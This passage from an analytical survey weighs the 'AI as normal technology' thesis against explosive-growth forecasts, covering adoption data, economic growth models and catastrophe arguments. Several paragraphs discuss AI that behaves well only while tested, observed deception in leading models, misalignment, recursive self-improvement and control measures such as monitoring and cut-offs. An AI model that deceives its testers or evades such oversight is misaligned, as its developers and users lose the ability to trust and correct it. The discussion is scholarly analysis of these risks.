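Adoption should be slowest where mistakes hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 ways organisations make decisions about individuals using statistical predictions, such as who is likely to commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems relied on regression, a decades-old technique, with a few variables chosen by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor found none that used transformers, the design behind today's chatbots.

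One reason for such caution is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic, an American company that makes hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its variables was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in testing the tool was using a sign that the doctor already suspected the disease.

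Regulation reinforces this caution. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, and the European Union has passed strict requirements for high-risk uses of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can also act in time when new dangers appear. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading seems to have contributed to a sudden plunge in US share prices, regulators introduced new automatic halts to trading.

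### From slow use to manageable risk

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's harms, like its benefits, arise mainly when people put it to use. If use grows slowly, people have many chances to intervene between the arrival of a new capability and its effects. They do not assume that companies will behave well. Steamboat makers, meatpackers and mine owners all competed by cutting corners on safety until regulators made them bear the cost.

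Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo has been cautious and leads the industry on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that safety explains much of why some companies did better than others, though their sample is only four companies, including Tesla. Their counterexample is social media, where companies raced to make their feeds more compelling and regulators were slow to respond, partly because researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds do. When a car crashes, by contrast, investigators can usually find the cause. Some uses of AI will resemble cars and others social media, so slow adoption helps most where people can see the harm and trace its cause.

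Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they leave out military AI, because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. This is a large gap, since armed forces were early users of both iron steamships and chips, at prices that few civilian buyers would pay.

Their case for human control is largely separate from their case for slow adoption. They doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who have AI to help them. A chess program leaves its human partner with nothing to add because the game rewards fast calculation, and they think few real tasks are like that. They predict that AI will not clearly beat trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or trained individuals at persuading others to act against their own interests. (They give little weight to experiments in which an AI talks people into donating a small bonus, since people often donate willingly.)

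If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, controlling AI is a familiar engineering problem. Organisations can audit a system before use, monitor it during use, limit its access to what its task requires, and install cut-offs that stop it when it crosses a limit. They need not trust the system completely or have a human approve every decision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to want these controls anyway, because a poorly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes.

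In his slides, Narayanan summarises their conclusion on catastrophic risk as "We have work to do but we're on track." They consider misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user, by far the most speculative of the catastrophic risks. They call a risk speculative if it might turn out to be zero once people know more. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. They argue that nuclear war is different because further observation is relatively unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

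In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make as many as it can. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no organisation would put such a system in charge of anything important. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked it to fetch them quickly would fail at that much smaller job, and its makers would shut it down. But this argument depends on early tests being informative, and they would be less informative if a system behaved well only while people were testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They treat it as an engineering problem that AI can help solve, and if detection fails, they rely on defences outside the model, such as better cybersecurity.

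They also refuse to put a probability on an AI catastrophe, because they think the question has no useful reference class. Consistent with this, they use the history of electricity and computing as a causal model of how technologies spread, and do not derive a base rate of disaster from it. So even on their account, the safe arrival of earlier general-purpose technologies is not direct evidence that AI will be safe.

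### What they have written since

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reduced the thesis to its basic causal argument. A long chain of events separates a more capable AI from its effects on society, and many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They called this a very weak claim, one that many readers find almost tautological. The claim does not establish the timescale, because even a long chain of events could take only five years if each step were quick.

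The guide also stresses that readers can accept the economic argument and reject the one about safety. The journalist Derek Thompson did this in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), which asked whether AI is normal. He agreed that its effects on jobs had been slow. American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. But he thought the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action.

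Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They conceded that an attacker does not have to retrain staff, satisfy regulators or reorganise an office before doing harm. Their argument about deliberate misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability and on how well society can strengthen its defences, and never relied on slow adoption.

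Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from software security. Programs that search automatically for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited most, since they could test their own systems thoroughly and repair what they found. For a short time during the transition, though, teenagers could bring down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, putting hospitals, schools and power grids at risk. They also estimate that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best private ones. There may therefore be only months to prepare for misuse, even if AI takes decades to raise productivity.

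The guide applied the framework even to AI that improves itself, but said in a footnote that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong in that case. This caveat has since become more prominent. In his July 2026 keynote lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as one that recursive self-improvement might cause. He added that he was not very worried about that possibility.

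Narayanan and Kapoor have also applied their framework to particular occupations, according to the list of their work in *At a glance*. A February 2026 essay, written with Justin Curl, argues that AI will not automatically make legal services cheaper, and a June 2026 essay explains why AI has not replaced software engineers. The guide had suggested that lawyers compete so fiercely that faster work can escalate the contest. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents twice as fast, each may file twice as many. Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding the original essay into a book, which they plan to publish in 2027.

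### Other versions of the view

In 2024 the economist Carlota Perez described AI as a powerful new phase of the computing revolution, rather than a revolution of its own. Her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) divides the period since the 1770s into five technological revolutions, each lasting roughly half a century. The fifth, the computing revolution, began in 1971 with Intel's microprocessor. In the first half of each revolution, investors pour money into the new technology and usually create a bubble. The benefits spread widely in the second half, after a crash, if governments and other institutions adapt.

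The choice of starting date affects how fast we should expect AI to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need decades of its own, as electricity did. But if AI is a late phase of computing, much of the slow work is done, because offices already have the computers, networks and digital records it needs. AI could then spread faster than electricity did and still be a normal technology. Perez's history also points to a different danger, that of financial crashes and gains that reach too few people.

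Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans disagree with a more basic assumption, that large AI models are intelligent agents in the making. In a 2025 article in *Science*, they argue that the models are cultural and social technologies, which let people use information that other people have accumulated. Writing, print, markets and bureaucracies do this too. A price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a chatbot condenses an enormous body of human writing into an answer, with some information lost in both cases.

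This comparison offers limited comfort, because print and markets changed who held power, and societies took a long time to develop institutions such as editing and regulation to deal with the results. Narayanan and Kapoor try to show that people could control AI much more advanced than today's, whereas Farrell and his colleagues mostly describe what large models are. Their description fits a chatbot that answers questions better than it fits a system that carries out a long series of actions on a user's behalf.

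Amar Bhidé, who studies innovation and business, puts more emphasis on users. In *The Venturesome Economy* (2008), he argued that a country's gains from new technology depend heavily on how willing its consumers and firms are to try unproven products and adapt them, wherever the underlying science came from. He has since taken a similarly unexcited view of AI, expecting many people to improve it in small steps. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that invention is only the first step. But if bold users drive progress, a country with many of them could advance much faster than the historical average.

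In a 2018 paper, Manuel Trajtenberg, who helped introduce the term "general-purpose technology", discussed predictions that AI would cause mass unemployment. Similar predictions about earlier technologies had proved wrong in the long run. He did not find this very reassuring, because the transition can be long and hard for the people who lose by it, and in a democracy their anger has political consequences. He therefore proposed steering research towards inventions that extend what workers can do and away from those that replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor share his concern for the people who lose out, but Trajtenberg was writing about employment, and the failure of past predictions about jobs is weak evidence against predictions of catastrophe.

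### The case that the boldest users set the pace

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than humans within a few years. In its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group accepts that some organisations will adopt AI slowly but denies that they matter much. It argues that hospitals buying sepsis software are among the most cautious customers in the economy, and that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI has an effect.

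The reply's examples come from professions that Narayanan and Kapoor would expect to be careful. A survey from around 2024 found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. Scott Alexander, a doctor who worked on the reply, thought the number felt right for his colleagues in the San Francisco area, who would type in a treatment plan and ask whether they had missed anything. Another survey found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. None of these people needed a committee to approve a purchase, because a general chatbot fits into a working day much as an assistant does.

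The group also has an example of recklessness from July 2025, when the social network X released an update to Grok, the chatbot built into its site. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down and then restored it, and people kept asking it factual questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such surveys mix risky uses with mundane ones. A poll by the American Medical Association also found that most doctors used AI, but that included software for transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor think even this use is sensible, because an unreliable tool can still be good at catching errors. The gap between 12 and 76 per cent is so large that it must reflect different questions or different samples of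 doctors. Neither figure shows how far medicine relies on AI, but doctors remain liable for malpractice however much they use it.

Alexander and his colleagues also dispute that the need for safety must keep learning slow. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, with far less practice than a self-driving car has needed. Self-driving cars therefore took two decades, they argue, because AI learned inefficiently from data, and future systems may learn more efficiently. This is a fair objection to treating the delay as inevitable, but it applies less well to medicine, where a drug trial takes time however clever the researchers are.

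The group also argues that the important users are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. AI laboratories are skilled, lightly regulated and eager to use their own products, so the usual obstacles to adoption hardly apply to them. If AI speeds up AI research there, the group expects recursive self-improvement to produce systems that could help overcome the obstacles elsewhere. A survey found that 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In July 2025 the American Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, earlier than *AI 2027* had predicted.

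The evidence for these three groups is uneven. The contracts are worth less than 0.1 per cent of annual American defence spending and are better evidence of intended use of AI than of actual use. The survey of government employees does not distinguish using AI to tidy an email from using it to set policy. The argument about laboratories is the most important, and the two sides differ most over it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not dispute that laboratories adopt AI quickly, but they deny that better methods would be enough to overcome obstacles outside the laboratory. In August 2026 they also published what they called early evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, and agents could speed up research considerably even if humans still did the open-ended parts.

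The two sides also disagree about how to treat uncertainty. AI Futures compares the dismissal of speculative risks with some people's reaction to Covid-19 in early March 2020. The economist Tyler Cowen described one camp that extrapolated the growth in cases and another that trusted base rates and expected the worst forecasts to fail, though it couldn't say exactly why. The first camp was right about Covid. Alexander and his colleagues acknowledge that one example proves little, and they cite the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a counterexample. But they are right that being very unsure whether something is dangerous is not a reason to act as if it were safe.

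### Number of users and depth of use

Both sides appeal to figures on adoption, and both sometimes use the same survey. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three years. But the same survey found that generative AI accounted for just 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. (The productivity estimate is a quarter of the estimate of hours, which amounts to assuming that people are about 25 per cent more productive while they use AI.)

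These figures are consistent. If 40 of a firm's 100 employees use AI for one hour in a 40-hour week, the firm can report that 40 per cent of its staff use AI, even though they use it in only 1 per cent of total staff hours. That share would rise to 2 per cent if 80 employees used AI for one hour each, and to 10 per cent if the original 40 used it for ten hours each. Hours of use are a better measure of how much work has changed than the number of users, which mostly reflects how easy it is to start.

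The comparison with personal computers is biased in AI's favour. A buyer in the early 1980s had to spend a large sum on a machine and probably used it a good deal afterwards, whereas someone trying a chatbot can use a web browser on a device they already own. According to the Census Bureau, 8 per cent of American households owned a computer in 1984, and the share did not pass half until 2000. Narayanan and Kapoor think it quite possible that, measured by intensity of use, AI has spread more slowly than the personal computer did.

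Electricity shows the same difference more clearly. Motors took two decades to provide half the power in American factories. That share measures depth of adoption, because it counts horsepower rather than the number of factories with a motor. But it still overstates how much had changed, because a mill like the one at Taftville, which used a single motor to turn its old shafts, would have counted as electrified. An office where everyone uses a chatbot to polish emails may be at the same stage as that mill.

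ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider almost meaningless because curious people will try anything with enough publicity. They noted that the total had apparently grown only to 200 million a year later. But by October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users, far more than curiosity is likely to explain. The press reported company revenue of about $4 billion in 2024 and $13 billion in 2025. Paying for a product is better evidence that people value it than trying it for free, though it does not show what they gained.

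Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the economists who ran the 2024 survey, found that about 55 per cent of working-age American adults used generative AI in August 2025. They estimated that workers used it for 5.7 per cent of working hours, up from 4.1 per cent nine months earlier. If that share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it would reach half of working hours in about 21 years, almost exactly as long as electric motors took. If it kept rising by the same proportion each year, it would get there in about five. Two results from one survey cannot show which path AI is on, and the share may level off long before it reaches half.

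Figures for firms vary even more with the question asked. In autumn 2025 about 10 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, up from less than 4 per cent two years earlier. When the Bureau reworded the question to cover any business function, the share was more than 17 per cent. A 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey found that 88 per cent of organisations used AI in at least one function. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each, while McKinsey's respondents are mostly larger companies, which count as users if a single department uses AI.

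Only 39 per cent of McKinsey's respondents reported any effect on their organisation's profit, and most of those thought it was below 5 per cent. The history of electric motors suggests that such limited effects are to be expected at an early stage. However, profit is an imperfect measure, because employees may keep the time they save and competition may force firms to pass the gains on to customers. National averages can also hide losses in small groups. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that copywriters and translators have lost a substantial number of jobs.

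The case for gradual economic change is fairly strong on present evidence, though use is deepening quickly from a low base. The same figures are much less informative about danger. Average hours of use matter for national productivity because millions of ordinary workers produce most of the output, but the average would barely change if one laboratory automated much of its research or one gang automated its cyberattacks. To fill part of this gap, Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their project for testing AI agents, into an early-warning system that identifies when agents become capable enough to transform work in particular fields, even if few people use them yet.

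## The view that AI belongs with the agricultural and industrial revolutions

The agricultural and industrial revolutions made economies grow faster, while electricity and computers changed how people worked but left the leading economies growing at about the same pace. Some economists and writers on AI risk think AI could speed up growth again, because it might take over inventing things as well as making them. If they are right, the decades that factories took to adopt electric motors are a poor guide to how much time people will have to adjust.

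### AI that replaces human labour

Garfinkel's handbook chapter accepts much of the case for AI as a normal technology. He thinks AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology, and that such technologies usually transform the economy, the armed forces and politics slowly and unevenly. His comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions applies only if AI eventually replaces human labour in most domains, which would make it what he calls a revolutionary technology.

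Steam engines and computers never met that condition. They made workers more productive, which, as the IMF points out, tended to raise demand for labour and wages. AI that could do nearly every job would be different, because its owners could make more of it, just as a mill owner can order more looms. The number of human workers can't be increased that quickly.

The two parts of Garfinkel's argument are compatible. AI could spread through offices as slowly as electricity spread through factories, and become revolutionary only when it could replace most workers. Today's adoption figures are therefore weak evidence against the larger claim. But that claim is conditional, so someone can accept it without believing that AI will meet the condition this century.

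### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) looked for a numerical pattern in the earlier revolutions. A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate, such as the farming era. In a May 2000 revision, he fitted a sequence of modes to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. There are no records of output for nearly all of that time, and most of the estimates come from the economist Brad De Long, who inferred output from population, reasoning that people long lived close to subsistence.

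| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 140 times |

Hanson included brain growth only for comparison, since it is not economic growth. His model treats the industrial transition as unfinished, which explains why the industry row doesn't match the world economy's doubling time of about 15 years when he wrote, and why its date of 2020 is much later than most historians would give for the industrial era. This transition was gradual because farming and industry helped each other, whereas farming took over abruptly from hunting because the two competed for land and labour.

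If another shift sped up growth as much as the farming transition did, the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, would fall to 1.3 weeks. With the industrial transition's speed-up, it would fall to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would double almost 23 times in a year and end the year about seven million times larger. Hanson called these suggestions fantastic, but added that similar predictions before the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic.

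Hanson's result depends heavily on how he drew the curves. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he rounds the three doubling times to a quarter of a million years, a thousand years and fifteen years. The same arithmetic gives a new doubling time of 3 to 12 weeks. His paper also contains a second model, which adds up four steady growth rates instead of blending three. It fits the past almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent compared with 1.7 per cent for the first model. But it gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to 4 years, and an economy that doubles in 4 years grows by only 19 per cent a year.

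Hanson trusted his dates even less than his growth rates. Depending on which earlier mode he used as a guide, the next transition could have come in 1963 or might not come until 2162. When he refitted his preferred model using only the data up to 1900, the industrial doubling time was nearly the same, at 6.4 years, but the transition moved from 2020 to about 2060. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, which seems about as strong a conclusion as two economic transitions can support.

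His account of how a new mode begins may be more useful than the forecast. He thinks it starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and attracts little notice until it is large. Suppose an automated sector makes up 1 per cent of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. In its first year it adds about one percentage point to total growth, as an ordinary boom could. After seven years it makes up half the economy, and total growth is above 50 per cent a year. National statistics would give little warning of such a change, but anyone watching the sector itself could see it coming.

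### The feedback loop between ideas and output

Hanson found a pattern but had only a loose explanation for it. Growth economists have a more exact one, which starts from how research adds to technology:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $dA/dt$ is how fast technology improves. The constant $\delta$ sets the overall pace. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra researchers help, and is usually below 1 because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\phi$ describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If it is between 0 and 1, old ideas help researchers find new ones, but not enough for a team of fixed size to keep improving technology by the same percentage each year. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find.

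For example, suppose technology starts out improving by 2 per cent a year and $\phi$ is 0.5. With a fixed number of researchers, technology takes 41 years to double, 59 years to double again, and 83 years to double a third time. Now suppose AI systems do the research, output doubles whenever technology does, and society spends a constant share of output on these systems. Each doubling of technology then doubles the number of AI systems that society can pay for.

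| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of researchers | 41 years | 59 years | 83 years |
| AI researchers double with output, $\lambda = 1$ | 29 years | 21 years | 15 years |
| AI researchers double with output, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 36 years | 38 years | 41 years |

In the second row, more output buys more researchers, who raise output again, and each round is quicker than the last. In the third row, the same loop operates, but researchers duplicate so much work that growth slows. Under these assumptions, growth accelerates only if $\lambda + \phi$ is greater than 1. The condition is easier to meet if AI also gets cheaper. If each doubling of technology halved the price of an AI researcher, the same budget share would buy four times as many, and growth would accelerate even with $\lambda$ at 0.4.

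Taken literally, the second row implies infinite technology after 100 years. A limit on something such as energy or raw materials would have to slow growth before then. The equation is therefore better evidence about the direction of change than about where it ends.

This loop once worked through population growth. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, and those ideas raised output. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) uses the loop to explain why world growth accelerated over the last 10,000 years. He dates its end to about 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as output rose. Growth has been roughly steady since about 1900. AI could restore the loop because people can buy more chips and electricity much faster than they can raise children to adulthood.

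Davidson defines explosive growth as an increase in world output of more than 30 per cent a year. At the recent rate of about 3 per cent, the world economy doubles every 20 to 30 years, whereas at 30 per cent it would double every 2 or 3. In 2021 he put the chance that advanced AI would cause explosive growth this century at 10 per cent or more. He got this figure by combining a chance of more than 30 per cent that human-level AI would arrive early enough with a chance of more than a third that explosive growth would follow. He also gave a chance of at least 25 per cent that growth will instead slow until the economy doubles only about every 50 years. He made these estimates before ChatGPT existed, so the part about when human-level AI will arrive is the most dated.

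Holden Karnofsky's version, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (also 2021), requires AI to do less than Garfinkel's does. It concentrates on systems that could do essentially all the human work involved in advancing science and technology, but not necessarily other jobs, such as cutting hair or caring for children. Karnofsky thinks automating research alone would be enough for explosive growth, even if people still made most goods. This is less certain than it sounds, because the standard models give their clearest results when machines do the research and also make the goods.

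### Doubts about the ancient record

The claim that growth has accelerated for 10,000 years depends on numbers that may be little better than guesses. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) is the most careful statistical version of the claim. It models world output as growing faster the larger it becomes, with random shocks. An exponent $B$ measures the effect of size, and growth is steady if $B$ is 0 and accelerates if it is higher. Using estimates back to 10,000 BC, Roodman put $B$ at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raised the growth rate by very roughly 46 per cent. Projected forward, his model reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047.

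Roodman reads the projection as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look. He does not expect infinite output, which would conflict with the laws of physics. The economy might grow much faster, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroyed something it depended on, such as natural resources.

Garfinkel, whose handbook chapter compares AI with these revolutions, is one of the strongest critics of the growth data. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he examined the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy ever since farming began. He traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He then looked at archaeological data that economists had apparently not used before, and found that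 the better-grounded series, if anything, fitted the claim poorly. He is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks this could just as well have been a single transition as the latest part of a long acceleration.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with him about much of the data but drew a different conclusion. Growth seems to have been faster between AD 1 and 1500 than before, but an error of 50 per cent in the estimated population of AD 1 could remove the difference, so Christiano gave up that piece of evidence. He still thought that the more reliable figures after 1500 showed continuous acceleration and fitted a series of sudden jumps badly. He also objected that a model with several separate growth rates has more adjustable numbers, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. The period after 1500 is also an imperfect test,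 because the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas probably raised population elsewhere, and that could happen only once.

In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky replied that his conclusions would survive if Garfinkel were right, though the case for them would be somewhat weaker. He argued that a history of sudden jumps leaves room for another one, and that the theoretical case for explosive growth doesn't depend on ancient data. This reply successfully defends the possibility of another jump. But if the record contains only two jumps with different causes, it gives little basis for estimating the probability of a third, and the argument then depends mostly on whether AI can complete the feedback loop.

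### A century and a half of steady growth

The modern record is much more reliable, and for the leading economies it shows no acceleration. American output per person has grown an average of about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820. Electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time without changing the trend much. In The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang point out that trend growth per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3 per cent a year. They think anyone should need strong evidence to expect something very different.

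World output has also grown more slowly in recent decades. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, which uses De Long's estimates, the doubling that ended in 1765 took about 200 years, the one that ended in 1975 took 15, and the next took 20. Even a constant growth rate may be too optimistic a description. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that the efficiency of economies rises by roughly the same amount each year instead of by the same percentage. If efficiency rises from 100 to 102 in one year and from 200 to 202 in a later year, the gain is the same but the growth rate has halved.

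Roodman replies that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume it, usually by having technology or population grow at a fixed rate. Population growth cannot be the whole explanation in the United States, because it fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s while output per person kept growing at much the same pace. In his summary for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Roodman adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. He thinks the current slowdown may be different, but nobody can be sure.

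Davidson answers that growth stopped accelerating at about the time that extra output stopped producing extra people, as one would expect from the feedback loop. If this explains the change, the century of steady growth is evidence of how economies grow when research labour is scarce, and AI would remove that scarcity. This is a better reply than pointing to ancient history, because it identifies what has to change before growth can accelerate again. But economists devised the explanation after seeing the data, and only one such break has happened.

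### Bottlenecks

Ramani and Wang's main objection is that an economy can be held back by whatever its machines do worst. They build on the economist William Baumol, who in the 1960s described how slow-improving services such as teaching absorb a growing share of spending. Their example is an economy that produces only opinion articles and buildings. Suppose half the workers do each job, and people want the two in fixed proportions. If AI makes writing 100 times faster, almost all the writers can move to construction and output roughly doubles, but making writing a million times faster would add almost nothing more.

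The same limit applies within research. A biologist's project might consist of reading papers, running experiments and waiting for ethics approval. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, the project would still take a tenth as long as before. Ramani and Wang conclude that AI must transform every essential step, including physical work, before runaway growth is possible. They also expect laws and habits to keep some steps slow. For instance, London Underground drivers earn nearly twice the national median wage, although the technology to replace at least part of their work has existed for decades.

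Their technical evidence dates from 2023, and some of it is now out of date. They cited a claim that engineers had comprehensively failed to make AI drivers, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. They also thought it significant that OpenAI had no immediate plans to train GPT-5, which the company released two years later. The economic argument doesn't depend on these examples, since houses would still have to be built and clinical trials run even if software became very capable.

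Supporters of the explosive view can accept all of this, since their strongest claims assume that machines do every essential task. If AI could design and operate good robots, human labor would no longer limit lab work and construction. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI will be able to do every essential task, and how soon. Bottlenecks are also a weaker argument against a large jump than against endless acceleration. If research became ten times faster and then stayed at that speed, this would not be an explosion in the mathematical sense, but it would still bring a century of discoveries in ten years.

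Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between temporary and lasting increases in productivity growth. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were buying light bulbs. Once that effect faded, output per hour stayed higher but no longer grew faster. Whether generative AI has a more lasting effect depends partly on how it changes the process of innovation, which they call a crucial open question.

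### The record of long-term predictions

People have predicted runaway growth before by extending a curve. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams generalised the doubling rate of coal production into a "Law of Acceleration". In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula to two thousand years of population estimates, and it gave an infinite number of people on Friday 13 November 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion and growing by less than 1 per cent a year, because the birth rate fell soon after they wrote.

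Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about advanced AI are less technical than they appear, because the participants disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can predict, and what shape technological progress takes over the long run. Knowing how current models work does not settle these questions, so historians and philosophers also have relevant expertise. Fisher and Severini think that people who regard the transformation as inevitable, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, bear the heaviest burden of argument. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but believes that a new one always takes over and that the overall acceleration dates back to the Big Bang.

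This criticism is much more damaging to Kurzweil than to Davidson or Garfinkel. Davidson gave explosive growth a modest probability and a slowdown a larger one, and Garfinkel's claim is explicitly conditional. Karnofsky also denies that sceptics can simply claim the safer default. He argues that because growth has changed pace dramatically before, a forecast that it will do so again should not face an extremely high burden of proof. Still, von Foerster's formula fitted the past well and failed when people's behaviour changed, and AI's feedback loop could break for some equally mundane reason.

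### Evidence on AI doing AI research

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, is the feedback loop within a single industry. The loop might start in AI research long before it affected the whole economy, because much of that research is writing code and analysing results. In the equation, $A$ becomes the quality of AI methods and $L$ becomes the research labour that people and AI systems supply together.

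So far the laboratories' own findings show no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The agents in the two case studies that Narayanan and Kapoor published in August 2026 could not yet do open-ended research, which is consistent with those findings. So there is no good evidence that a self-sustaining loop has begun.

It is harder to say how close one might be. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, doubling the pace of research takes nearly six times as much research labour ($2^{1/0.4} \approx 5.7$), so AI could be doing most of the work in a laboratory before the pace doubled. Bottlenecks have the same effect. If AI did half of each project instantly and people did the other half as slowly as before, the pace would only double. Computing power is a likely bottleneck, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a thousand AI researchers who share the same chips cannot run a thousand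 times as many experiments.

A doubling of pace would also not show that the acceleration was self-sustaining. It would be important in itself, but the pace might then stay at the new level. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI must produce a further improvement that is at least as large in proportion and takes less time. The most informative evidence would be several successive measurements of research speed, together with the amount of computing power used. Figures for how much code AI writes are less useful, because writing code may not be what limits progress.

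### From faster growth to catastrophe

Explosive growth would not in itself be a catastrophe, so any argument that it would lead to one needs at least one further premise. If output grew by 30 per cent a year and people shared the gains, an ordinary family could be twice as rich within three years. The Industrial Revolution eventually made people much richer and longer-lived, although many suffered during it.

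One possible premise is that AI would speed up dangers more than protection against them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider what would happen if a century of progress took a decade, and they list highly destructive technologies among the challenges. As a rough illustration, governments took 23 years after the first atomic bombs to agree on a treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. If technology moved ten times faster but diplomacy did not, 23 years would bring 230 years' worth of new weapons. But the premise could be wrong, because AI might also speed up vaccine development, inspections and negotiations.

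Another premise is that very capable AI systems would pursue goals that nobody intended. Karnofsky's 2021 series on Cold Takes rightly treats this separately from explosive productivity, because AI that automated all of science while reliably following instructions would transform the economy without taking control of it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also list concentration of power and lock-in of particular values. Garfinkel's condition helps explain this danger. Rulers have always needed people to work and fight for them, which gives those people some power to refuse. If machines did both jobs, a small group might keep power without anyone else's cooperation. This would be an existential catastrophe if it lasted forever, but showing that it would last requires a separate argument.

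Each extra premise lowers the probability of the whole chain. If explosive growth has a 10 per cent chance of happening, as Davidson estimates, and a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, the risk by this route is 2 per cent. Both numbers are disputable, and the second has no historical base rate because neither earlier revolution involved machines that could replace the people who made them.

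## The view that AI is unlike any earlier technology

Steam engines and chips had no aims, and they needed people to build them, maintain them and decide what they were for. Writers who see no real precedent for AI expect advanced systems to differ in both respects. Such a system could pursue a goal for months using methods it chose itself, while other machines did the work that kept it running.

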